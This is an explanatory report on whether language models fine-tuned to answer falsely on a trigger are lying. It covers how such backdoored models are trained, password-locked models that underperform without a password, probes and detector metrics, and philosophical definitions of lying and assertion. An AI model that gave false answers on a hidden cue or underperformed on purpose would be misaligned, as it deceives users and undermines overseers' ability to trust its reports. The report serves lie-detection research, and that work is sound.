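# Whether language models trained to say false things on a cue are lying

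## How a model comes to say false things on a cue

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is. Chat assistants repeat this step until an answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further and change what it says. Since 2023, researchers have used further training to produce models that generally answer questions correctly but answer falsely whenever the input contains a certain feature, the cue. They disagree about whether such a cue-trained model lies. The disagreement matters in practice because researchers use the same models to test lie detectors, which are methods for classifying whether a model's statement is a lie.

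The rest of this report uses an invented example. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model answers "Canberra", but if the user signs the message as Maria, it answers "Sydney". It also tells Maria that the largest planet is Saturn and that Charles Dickens wrote *Jane Eyre*, while giving other users the correct answers, Jupiter and Charlotte Brontë. The model does the same with questions that never came up in training.

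Researchers have built models of this kind. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a "Soft-Trigger" model, which answers falsely when a trigger appears in the conversation.

### Training on a cue

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, describes it as further training on a dataset of prompts and responses, which adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more likely. To build the Maria model, a developer first collects questions that the model already answers correctly. Otherwise, the model might give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, started with 3,688 such questions, trained on 2,579 of them and kept 1,109 for testing. The developer then writes two examples for each question, one with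 Maria's signature and one without. When the question is about the capital of Australia, the target answer is "Sydney" with the signature and "Canberra" without it.

Training runs through these pairs again and again. For each pair, the program computes how probable the model currently makes the target answer, turns that into a penalty called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the standard objective token by token. For a single pair it is

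$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th token of the target answer, *y<sub>&lt;t</sub>* stands for the target tokens before it, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns. The sum can leave out the prompt, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions; Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compute it this way.

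As a made-up example, if "Sydney" is one token and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 on Maria's prompt before training, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If training raises that probability to 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.05. The unsigned prompts still have "Canberra" as their target, so a model that said "Sydney" to everybody would have a high loss on those. The loss is low on both sets only if the answer depends on the name.

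The formula contains a prompt, a target and the model's own probabilities. It has no term for what the model believes, for a motive, or for what Maria ends up thinking. "Sydney" and "Canberra" enter it in the same way. The developer knows that one of them is false, but nothing in the procedure marks it as false. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) even calls supervised fine-tuning no different from pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns to predict ordinary text.

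Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that standard fine-tuning shapes a model's "actions, not beliefs". This correctly describes what the loss measures, but it is less certain to hold for the trained model. Training changes whichever weights reduce the loss, and these may include the weights that store the model's facts about Australia.

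### Three descriptions of one answer

Smith and colleagues raise several possibilities for a model with a trained trigger, like the one that tells Maria "Sydney": the model may "know" that its answer is false, the false answer may be hard-coded, or training may have led the model to treat the trigger as changing which answer is right. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) draws much the same distinctions for a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green.

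On one description, the model tells Maria a knowing falsehood. It believes, while answering her, that the capital is Canberra, but it says Sydney. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood by what the model believes in the context of the statement itself, so correct answers to other users do not establish what the model believes when Maria asks.

A learned reflex would need much less. The name triggers a wrong city, and neither a belief that the answer is false nor an aim concerning Maria plays any part. The reflex could even use the stored fact, retrieving "Canberra" and replacing it with a neighbouring city, without anything in the model representing the result as false.

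Under switched belief, Maria's name changes what the model takes to be the right answer. A question about London may have a different answer in a discussion of a fantasy novel than in a geography lesson, and someone who gives the novel's answer to its readers is not lying. Training could likewise have taught the model that messages signed by Maria belong to a setting in which Australia's capital is Sydney, in which case it would be answering her sincerely.

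All of these descriptions predict "Sydney" for Maria and "Canberra" for everyone else. If three models, one fitting each description, all give "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 on Maria's prompt, each has a loss of 0.05 there, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities. Which sort of model training produces depends on which is easiest to reach from the starting weights, and that has to be found by experiment. Even a long transcript of the model's answers to Maria will not show which sort it is if the transcript contains only questions of the trained type.

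### Avoiding the truth, following a rule, copying a weaker model

A model can also learn to say "Sydney" from quite different training targets, and these require it to know different things. The table lists three hypothetical versions of the Maria model.

| What the training targets reward | Maria asks about Australia | Maria asks about France | Knowledge the task requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the true answer | Sydney or Melbourne, never Canberra | Lyon or Marseille, never Paris | The right answer, so as to exclude it |
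| A fixed wrong rule: name the largest city | Sydney | Paris | City sizes |
| Imitating a weaker model | Whatever the weaker model says, perhaps Sydney | Probably Paris | How the weaker model tends to answer |

In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained for avoidance, with an "Assistant 1" that always answers truthfully and an "Assistant 2" that always answers falsely. Avoidance is the most demanding target, at least when the options are few. A model with no information about the truth would get about half of balanced true-or-false questions right by guessing, so to get nearly all of them wrong, it has to use the correct answer somewhere in its computation. The inference is weaker with open questions, because a model that answered a question about Australia's capital by naming Australian towns at random would almost never say Canberra. For such questions, the evidence is that the wrong answers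 are plausible and still never correct. Even where the correct answer clearly feeds into the computation, it might do so as part of a reflex.

Fixed rules for giving false answers differ in how much they depend on the true answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to err systematically whenever the name "Bob" appears. In one task, the model judges sums and must accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so that 45 + 23 = 78 counts as correct. The obvious way to do this is to work out 68 first. In another, the model judges whether a city is the capital of its region, and the wrong rule is to say yes if the city is the region's most populous. The model can follow that rule without knowing which city is the capital. This is the closest published example to the "Sydney" answer, although the models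 learned the rule poorly.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small model that learns to answer questions about capitals correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. After the phrase "Quartz ledger:", it instead endorses whatever the user suggested, so a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito is told that it is. The model needs no knowledge of geography to do this, because it can copy the city from the question.

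Greenblatt and colleagues trained capable models to imitate the answers of much weaker ones unless a password is present. For programming problems, a model with 7 billion weights imitated one with about 1 billion. The cue for false or poor answers is therefore the missing password. The weaker model makes mistakes because it lacks the knowledge or skill to answer correctly, though it is sometimes right. The stronger model has to predict those answers, including the errors, and can often do so without working out the correct answer.

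The Maria model in the running example is an avoider. Its training targets are plausible wrong answers that follow no common rule, so it is the kind of model most likely to be knowingly saying something false.

### Looking inside, and keeping score

If the model's answers aren't enough to tell which description is right, researchers can look at how the model produces them. As a model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. The most common kind, the linear probe, takes the activations *h* at one layer and one token and computes a score *w·h + b*, where *w* and *b* are fitted to examples with known labels. If a probe fitted on ordinary statements still classifies "Sydney" as false while the model is saying it to Maria, that is some evidence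 against the idea that its belief has switched.

Recent measurements suggest that training can tie what a model treats as true to a feature of the prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a small model on documents about some ten thousand false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag, translated the model's intermediate activations into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared for the original model but hardly appeared for the trained one, which processed the tagged falsehoods much as it processed true facts. However, the training texts were articles and textbook passages written as though the facts were true. These are richer than one-word wrong answers, so the result does not show that training on pairs like Maria's would have the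 same effect.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that some kinds of training shift a model's apparent beliefs much more than others. They used probes to score statements on a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. Fine-tuning a large model to speak as a historical figure such as Darwin raised the scores of that figure's outdated beliefs by only 0.05, although the model played the part convincingly. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

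Researchers mostly use two measures to report how well a lie detector, such as a probe, performs. Suppose a detector gives each answer a score, with higher scores for more suspicious answers. Four answers to Maria score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and four answers to other users score 0.65, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer to Maria scores above a randomly chosen answer to someone else. There are 16 such pairs, and Maria's answer scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. As Al Zami and colleagues point out, a value below 0.5 means that the detector ranks honest answers above lies.
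- Balanced accuracy requires a threshold. It averages the share of lies that the detector catches and the share of honest answers that it lets pass, and guessing again gives 0.5. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches three of the four answers to Maria and passes three of the other four, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. With the threshold at 0.8 it catches one and passes all four, which makes 0.625.

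Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores, so a detector can rank answers well and still do badly at a strict threshold. Strict thresholds are common. Cooney and colleagues, for example, set theirs so that a probe flags about 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

Both figures require answers that someone has already labelled as lies, and the need for such answers is the main reason for building cue-trained models. Lies that a model produces of its own accord may be rare and subtle, which makes them hard to collect in quantity, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note. Fine-tuning gives researchers a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. The model produces thousands of false answers, along with honest answers to the same questions, and researchers can label each answer by whether the cue was present.

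Those labels assume that the model's false answers to Maria are lies. Cooney and colleagues argue that a fair test needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and the presence of Maria's name in the prompt isn't enough to establish that. In the worked example, the answer to Maria that scored 0.3 counts as a lie that the detector missed. If that answer was a reflex, or sincere, the low score was correct and the label was wrong.

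## What definitions of lying require of the speaker

Marking the answers to Maria as lies assumes a definition of lying, and philosophers have proposed more than a dozen. Nearly all of them require the speaker to disbelieve what they say. Whether the Maria model meets that requirement depends on what it takes for a model to believe something, which is a hard question. Suppose for now that the model does believe the capital is Canberra when it answers "Sydney". It may still not be lying, because a liar also has to state or assert something and, on many definitions, intend something by it.

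### The traditional definition

On the traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets it out, to lie is to make a believed-false statement to another person with the intention that this person believe it to be true. That gives four conditions:

- The speaker makes a statement, in words or in other conventional signs such as Morse code or a nod.
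- The speaker believes that the statement is false.
- The speaker addresses it to someone whom they take to be a person able to understand it.
- The speaker intends that this person believe it.

On this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else, so he is lying, even though the guards find the man in the cemetery. A lie also doesn't have to deceive anyone. If Maria grew up in Canberra and doesn't believe the answer, it could still be a lie.

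A statement can be a lie even if it is true, as long as the speaker believes it is false, so researchers can mislabel a model's answers if they only check them against the facts. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty, and has learned to avoid the answer it believes is right. It tells Maria "Astana", which is correct. This is a lie if the model meets the other conditions, but anyone checking the answer against an atlas would mark it as honest. Developers reduce this problem by keeping only questions that the model already answers correctly, as Pacchiardi and colleagues did.

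Most philosophers also distinguish lying from misleading. Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, gives the example of a doctor whose dying patient asks after her son. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows he has since been killed. "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be misleading, because the doctor believes the sentence and leaves the patient to draw the false conclusion. The Maria model directly names the wrong city, so if its answer is dishonest at all, it is a lie rather than misleading.

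### Lies that nobody is supposed to believe

The intention to deceive is the condition philosophers dispute most. Thomas Carson imagines a student who cheated in an exam and has to see the dean. The dean knows he cheated, and the student knows this. But the dean never punishes students who don't confess, so the student says he didn't cheat. He isn't trying to convince anyone, but he still seems to be lying. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie.

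If the student is lying, the traditional definition is too narrow. According to Marsili's *Group Assertions and Group Lies* (2023), examples like this one persuaded most contemporary scholars that lying usually involves deception but doesn't have to. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that bald-faced falsehoods aren't assertions and therefore aren't lies. Jennifer Lackey instead widens the condition so that a liar must intend to be deceptive, which includes trying to conceal information. Don Fallis replies that nobody can conceal from people what they already know. Marsili makes the same point with a robber named Pete, who denies having been at the scene only because a denial will lower his bail. The police have him on video, so Pete can withhold a confession but has no information to conceal from them.

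I would side with Fallis and Marsili in that exchange, except that ordinary speakers' judgments about such cases count against them.

 

*Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) cites studies in which most people call bald-faced lies lies, but also say that the speaker intended to deceive. Bald-faced lies are therefore weaker evidence than many philosophers have assumed that someone can lie, in the everyday sense, without intending to deceive.

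A definition without the intention to deceive needs some other way to keep jokes, novels and stage lines from counting as lies. The usual replacement is assertion, or something close to it:

- For Carson, a liar warrants the truth of the statement, which means promising or guaranteeing, usually implicitly, that it is true. Jennifer Saul requires only that speakers take themselves to be in a context where such a guarantee is in force.
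- For Andreas Stokke, a liar says something they believe to be false and proposes to add it to the common ground, the stock of things that everyone in the conversation takes as given.
- For Marsili, asserting something means saying it explicitly, presenting it as true and becoming committed to it. A committed speaker owes reasons if someone challenges the claim, and faces social sanctions, such as a damaged reputation, if it turns out to be false.

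Other philosophers require both assertion and an intent to deceive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that a liar asserts something in conditions that the liar believes justify the listener's trust, which makes lying a breach of faith. Philosophers within the same camp also disagree. Roy Sorensen objects that nobody can guarantee the truth of a statement that everyone present knows to be false, so the student in Carson's own example isn't lying by Carson's definition.

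The dispute matters for the Maria model because the model might know that "Sydney" is wrong and have no aim concerning what Maria believes. The model would then not be lying under the traditional definition, but it might be under a definition based on assertion. That definition still requires an intention to assert, which Carson's student has because he wants his denial on the record. A model could lack that intention too.

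### What people say about a lying robot

Philosophers who define lying treat ordinary judgements about what counts as a lie as evidence. Viebahn says the aim is to balance survey data with theoretical argument, since everyday intuitions can conflict and experiments can be interpreted in more than one way. An early experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay in 1981 varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The speaker's belief most influenced whether people called the statement a lie, and actual falsity influenced it least.

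Kneer tested whether people apply the same concept to machines. In his story, a hotel guest asks the receptionist, Ken, whether he can speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. In half of the versions the manager was in her office, and in the other half she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, which made his claim accidentally true. Each participant read one version. Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333.

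| | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Said that Ken lied when his claim was false | 92% | 92% |
| Said that Ken lied when his claim was accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

The gap in the lower row was not statistically significant. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human. In every version, roughly three quarters or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest, although fewer said so of the robot than of the human when the claim was accidentally true. When the claim was false, the share who called it a lie was about ten percentage points higher than the share who saw an intention to deceive, so a few participants seem not to have required that intention for a lie.

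These results are evidence against the idea that "lie" applies only to humans. They can't show that any actual machine lies, because the story supplies the facts that are in dispute about the Maria model. Participants learn from it what Ken knows and thinks, and that the robot makes its own decisions. They might answer quite differently if the story described a robot trained to say "not in the hotel" whenever it saw a red tie, and didn't mention its thoughts.

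Stating a speaker's intention to deceive can change whether people judge the speaker to be lying. In an experiment that Viebahn reports, participants read fifteen stories in which a speaker only implied something false, and on average they judged the speaker to be lying in two. When Alex Wiegmann reran the stories with the speaker's intention to deceive stated explicitly, ratings rose in all fifteen and were clearly on the lying side of the scale in nine.

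People's reactions also depend on what a machine lies about. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a survey in which 498 people each read about one of three kinds of robot deception. Participants disapproved most of a robot that hid a capacity or internal state it had. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports that they accepted a robot's lie about the outside world that spared someone pain.

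Kneer grants that robots may lack intentions in the demanding sense some philosophers have in mind, but thinks this matters little in practice, because people judge and treat robots according to their everyday understanding of minds. That is a good reason to take the surveys seriously as evidence of whom people will blame or trust. But a researcher who wants to know whether a detector has missed a lie needs to know what was going on in the model, which surveys can't show.

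### The trainer as the liar

Perhaps the person who trained the model is the one lying. People can lie through things that are not persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who enters false answers at a bank's cash machine. The philosopher Philip Nickel extends the idea to machines that talk. As *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) recounts, he compares the case to that of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says.

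This fits some cases well. A developer might build the model to mislead a particular person, Maria, and send her a link to it. If the developer wrote "Sydney" as the target answer, knowing that it is wrong and wanting her to believe it, then the developer is lying to her, and the model might be no more of a liar than a letter would be.

The case is harder when Maria asks a question the developer never considered, such as the capital of Peru, and the model says "Cusco". Marsili borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the animator, who physically produces the words, the author, who chooses them, and the principal, who is responsible for them. A company's spokesperson can improvise within limits and still speak for the company. Likewise, the model could choose "Cusco" itself while the developer remained the principal.

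However, a liar also has to disbelieve the particular statement, and the developer has never thought about Cusco. The developer has only a general belief that whatever the model tells Maria will be false. The definitions above don't specify whether that is enough. It probably should be, since a developer who saw the answer would disbelieve it without looking anything up.

People can lie to strangers, as they do in tax returns, advertisements and mass emails, so it matters little whether the trainer ever meets the listener. The trainer's purpose matters more. Researchers who build a cue-trained model to test a lie detector don't want any user to believe its false answers. But if they publish the weights, a company that knows nothing about the cue might put the model into a homework app, where a pupil named Maria asks for the capital of Australia and reads "Sydney". The researchers never meant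 to mislead her, though they may have been careless, and the company thinks its app gives correct answers. No human has lied to Maria, even though the model performed the same computation that it would have performed for a malicious developer.

So the trainer is the liar in some deployments, but not all. Williams and Bayne similarly object to Nickel that ordinary conversations with chatbots often have no clear principal. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that we must attribute speech acts to the chatbots themselves to make sense of our dealings with them. Users may have to do this, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbots perform those acts.

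Even when the trainer is lying, the model may also be lying, just as a press officer who reads out a statement she knows to be false is lying along with her employer. A probe might detect something like the press officer's knowledge in a model's activations, but it could not detect a lie that depended only on the trainer's intentions.

### Companies as speakers without ordinary minds

People also accuse companies and governments of lying, although a company has no mind in the ordinary sense. In an example Marsili adapts from the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the board's involvement in faking the tests is beyond doubt, but a legal loophole protects its members as long as the company denies that they knew. The company issues the denial, expecting nobody to believe it. Marsili counts this as a lie by the group and concludes that group lying doesn't require an intention to deceive.

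His definition also loosens the condition on belief. A group lies if its assertion expresses a state of mind and the group is closer to the opposite state than to the one expressed. For belief, this means the group is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. A security council that thinks Iraq probably has no weapons of mass destruction, but announces that it does, is lying even though it doesn't fully believe that Iraq has none. An oil company that calls a chemical safe without having checked, and has no view either way, is not lying. Marsili follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in calling such talk bullshit.

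Both examples apply to language models. The Maria model wouldn't need to be certain about Canberra to lie about it. But a model trained to imitate a weaker one may resemble the oil company. If nothing in the model favors or disfavors the answer it copies, that answer is a false statement but not a lie.

The comparison with a company is limited because a company is made of people. Investigators can ask its staff what they believe, and a court can fine it. A model has no members to supply the beliefs or bear the penalties. Marsili leaves open what a group's belief consists in. On some accounts, a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept. Lackey objects that a group could then avoid any charge of lying by agreeing to accept its own false statement. Switched belief would let a developer avoid the charge in the same way, since the model would answer Maria sincerely only because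 somebody had arranged for it to.

### Does the Maria model assert anything?

The answer "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital looks like an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion distinguishes the surface properties by which a competent speaker recognises an assertion, such as the indicative mood, from the deeper properties that make it one. The dispute about machines concerns the deeper properties. On Chisholm and Feehan's analysis, even making a statement, which sounds less demanding than asserting, requires the speaker to believe that the words have a standard meaning and to intend the listener to recognise that the speaker is using them that way. In an example from Williams and Bayne, ants that happened to trace a sentence in the sand would not be saying anything.

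Williams and Bayne see three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Part of the function of a chatbot's output is arguably to inform, since people would not keep using chatbots that rarely informed them. Chatbots also seem to switch between asserting and other uses of language, such as asking, warning and storytelling. And they often explain their claims, defend them when a user challenges them, or withdraw them when given contrary evidence, as people do.

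A cue-trained model complicates the argument from function. Training selected the answers to other users for being true and the answers to Maria for being false. If each kind of answer gets its function from what training selected it for, then "Sydney" does not have the function of informing Maria, and it fails one of the tests for assertion. But human lies would also fail a test that narrow. It makes more sense to say that the model's answers to factual questions, as a class, have the function of informing, and that the answers to Maria exploit that function. Philosophers in the tradition of Paul Grice similarly hold that people can speak uncooperatively only against a background of regular cooperation. The model's honest answers to other users provide such a background.

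Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept that some fine-tuned models may produce outputs with the right function. They deny that these models assert anything, because an asserter must also be open to sanction by those it deals with. According to Williams and Bayne, this involves listeners keeping track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker being sensitive to that, and the loss of credibility being bad for the speaker. A thermometer that recalibrated itself after enough complaints would have the first two features, but we would not say it had been punished. Maria can stop trusting the model and its developer can retrain it, but neither is bad for the model unless it has interests of some kind.

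Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also concludes that language models cannot make assertions, but his argument is about respect. People who cooperate in a conversation respect each other by taking each other's goals into account and acting accordingly, and anyone who receives this kind of respect owes it in return. Almotahari argues that we owe language models no such respect, so they cannot be showing it to us. They therefore lack the ability to speak cooperatively, which assertion requires. Defenders of machine assertion reply that passengers learn the same thing in the same way from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it, so if the employee's announcement is an assertion, the computer's should be too. Almotahari answers that human assertion passes on knowledge through cooperation, which a machine's announcement does not.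 He also says that his use of the word "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology, and a reader who prefers a broader use can accept much of his argument and still count "Sydney" as an assertion.

Some philosophers take intermediate positions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe, so "Sydney" would be a lie only within the fiction. Williams and Bayne propose a category of proto-assertion, modelled on how the ability to assert develops, and consider some chatbots borderline cases of it, so the answer to Maria would be at most a borderline lie.

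All of these objections also apply to the true answers the model gives other users, and to any false answer an ordinary chatbot gives without special training. If machines cannot assert, they cannot lie, and a lie detector for models has nothing to detect. Anyone who builds one has either set this objection aside or settled for a substitute. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes two substitutes. One is to weaken the definition of lying until it no longer mentions mental states. The other is to look inside models for states that work much as beliefs, intentions and assertions do in people. Only the second gives a detector that reads activations something to look for. Even then, a cue-trained model differs from a human liar with respect to the listener, intention and control.

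### The listener, the intention and control

Maria's name could identify the person asking, or it could work as a bare trigger, like the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in Khilar's model. To test this, another user could write "my friend Maria says hello" and then ask about Australia. If the model still says "Sydney", it is responding to the name and not to the person. That alone would not violate the addressee condition, which requires the speaker to address someone it takes to be a person who can understand, but not to single her out.

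In most experiments, a script rather than a person sends the question and saves the reply, and the researchers who read the reply know that it is false. Under the traditional definition, the reply can still be a lie, because someone who mistakes a wax dummy for a person can lie to the dummy. Saul's definition is harder to apply. She discusses people who recite slogans demanded by a totalitarian state, where speakers and listeners all know that the slogans are false, and she suggests with some hesitation that they may not be lying. By her test, it would matter whether the model takes the exchange for a real conversation or for an exercise in which nobody relies on the answers.

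Kneer notes that, for most scholars, doing something intentionally requires a desire or similar attitude in favour of the result and some awareness of bringing it about. Training does not reward the model for convincing Maria, because the loss does not depend on what she ends up thinking. A model might still acquire the aim of convincing her, perhaps because its earlier training on human text makes a deceptive character an easy way to fit the new examples. But the false answer is not evidence of that aim, since training would produce the same answer without it.

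Lying may also require control over what one says. Imagine a man who has been conditioned to say "Sydney" whenever a bell rings. He knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra. A visitor asks him what the capital is, the bell rings, and he says "Sydney". He has said something he believes to be false in answer to a sincere question, but it would be odd to call him a liar. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that the concept of assertion depends on "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe", and the man did not decide to say "Sydney".

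Alan Donagan's definition requires a liar to speak freely, so a witness who gives false testimony because a gangster has threatened him is not lying. Carson says that he is. The witness under duress weighed the threat against the truth and could have told the truth despite the danger. The man conditioned to respond to the bell had no such choice, so there are much stronger grounds for denying that he lied.

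The Maria model resembles him in that training made it overwhelmingly likely to answer falsely whenever the cue appears. But it has no fixed word to repeat, and must find a suitable wrong answer to each new question. If the bell instead made the man give a plausible wrong answer to whatever he had just been asked, he would have to use his knowledge to do it, though he still couldn't stop himself. Many people would then be inclined to say that he lies and cannot help it. The phrase "compulsive liar" would make no sense if lying required the ability to stop.

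This suggests that a complete absence of choice matters less than whether the speaker's knowledge that the answer is false helps to produce it. In a learned reflex, by definition, that knowledge plays no part. Belief alone is not enough either, because a model could believe that the capital is Canberra while a separate mechanism produced "Sydney". Experimenters can also look for some degree of control. Maria could add that an ambulance crew needs the correct city, or ask the model to stop pretending. If the model answers "Canberra" when given a good reason, the false answer is more like a choice than a reflex.

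The table shows whether the answer "Sydney" is a lie under each definition, assuming the model believes the answer is false when giving it.

| Definition | What it requires besides disbelief | Verdict on "Sydney", if the model disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | A statement to a person, intended to make her believe it | A lie only if the model also aims to make Maria believe it, which its training does not show |
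| Chisholm and Feehan | An assertion in conditions that the speaker thinks justify the listener's trust | A lie only if the model represents Maria as having reason to trust it |
| Donagan | A statement made freely to a responsible, rational person, with the intention to deceive | Not a lie if the cue forces the answer, and otherwise as for the traditional definition |
| Carson | A false statement whose truth the speaker guarantees | A lie if a chatbot's factual answers carry a guarantee that the model itself gives |
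| Saul | Saying it while taking oneself to be in a context of guarantee | A lie if the model treats the exchange as one in which Maria can rely on its answers |
| Stokke | Saying it and proposing to add it to the common ground | A lie if the model can make such a proposal, whatever it wants Maria to believe |
| Marsili | An explicit assertion that commits the speaker | A lie if the model can owe reasons and face sanctions; not a lie if sanctions require interests that it lacks |

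## When a model counts as believing the truth

The verdicts in the table above all assume that the model believes "Sydney" is false when it says it to Maria. Researchers who build lie detectors usually call a statement a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model is asserting anything or wants to convince anyone. But they disagree about when the model has to hold that belief, and whether some versions of the Maria model are lying depends on the answer.

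### Two rules for calling an answer a lie

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, counts a statement as a lie if the model generally believes it is false, even if nothing in the model registers the falsehood at that moment. By this definition, a model lies if it knows the capital of France but names another city because it is temporarily confused. The answer would be a genuine error only if the model behaved, across many different contexts, as though the wrong city were the capital.

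Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, require more. For them, the model must know that it is lying in the same context in which it lies. The two positions can be written as rules:

- The general-belief rule (Wang and colleagues): a statement is a lie if the model generally believes it is false, whatever happens inside the model while it makes the statement.
- The in-context rule (Cooney and colleagues): a statement is a lie if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement.

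Neither rule requires an intention to deceive. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a model to answer incorrectly and then asks for the capital of France. If the model says "Toronto", it has lied by their definition, although it probably didn't expect the user to believe it.

| What happens when Maria asks | General-belief rule | In-context rule |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood: the model believes the capital is Canberra and says "Sydney" | Lie | Lie |
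| Learned reflex: the model generally believes it is Canberra, but nothing registers that "Sydney" is false | Lie | Not a lie |
| Switched belief: the model takes Sydney to be right for Maria and Canberra to be right for everyone else | Lie, if what it believes with other users counts as its general belief | Not a lie |
| No general belief: the model's beliefs vary with the context, and none of them is its "real" one | No verdict | Lie only if the model believes, with Maria, that "Sydney" is false |

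Wang and colleagues acknowledge the case in the last row. They write that a model that contradicts itself between two contexts might sincerely believe different things in each, so it isn't necessarily lying in either. They think their own test models mostly avoid this problem.

Several models could process Maria's question in exactly the same way but differ in how many other names trigger false answers. If only Maria's name does, the model generally believes the answer is Canberra, and "Sydney" is a lie. If half of all names do, the model has no general belief, and the rule doesn't settle whether "Sydney" is a lie. So under the general-belief rule, whether a model is lying to Maria can depend on what it tells other people, even if it processes her question in the same way. Wang and colleagues' password-locked model raises a similar problem because it answers badly by default, and they concede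 that its wrong answers are less clearly lies.

Cooney and colleagues describe the Anthropic position more loosely, as counting a statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in *any* context. That version would give the wrong result for a model whose belief changes with its audience. If the model believes the answer is Sydney when it talks to Maria, then its correct answer to everyone else, "Canberra", contradicts a belief it holds in some context and would also count as a lie.

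The in-context rule sometimes covers cases that the general-belief rule does not. Suppose Maria pastes in an email saying her train leaves at nine, and the model tells her it leaves at ten. The model has no general belief about her train, because the fact appears only in this conversation. Wang and colleagues want to count false statements about information in the prompt as lies, so they have to read "generally" narrowly here, perhaps as what the model would say about the same email if nothing pushed it to answer falsely.

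### What each rule is for

Wang and colleagues chose their definition because they want to oversee models that know more than the people checking them. Suppose the Maria model advises chemists on new compounds and tells Maria that a compound is safe but tells everyone else that it is toxic. No chemist can yet check which is true, but the developer can still learn that something is wrong by asking the model again without Maria's signature. According to Wang and colleagues, their definition picks out exactly the false statements that someone could in principle catch with access to the model and no outside knowledge. The developer would want to catch the answer about the compound even if the model gave it by reflex.

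They add that detecting such a statement may involve getting the model to consider whether it is true, for instance by asking it directly. This can make the model aware of a falsehood it was not aware of when it first answered.

If a false answer counts as a lie whenever the model could recognise the mistake, then ordinary slips count as lies. A person who says "Tuesday" while knowing that it is Wednesday has misspoken rather than lied. Wang and colleagues accept this consequence for models. When they ran their lie classifiers on answers to everyday requests, most of the classifiers flagged around 5% of the answers. They consider this plausibly close to the true rate of dishonest answers, since their definition of dishonesty includes mistakes that the model could recognise.

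Cooney and colleagues want detectors to target the signal associated with lying. If a model answers "Sydney" by reflex, that signal may be absent. They also want detectors to support ambitious claims such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal, with at least 95% probability". A detector that responds to general misbehaviour could not support such a claim. They grant that it could still be useful as one auditing tool among several, and that for this purpose it may be enough to show that a test model behaves badly, without showing what it believes.

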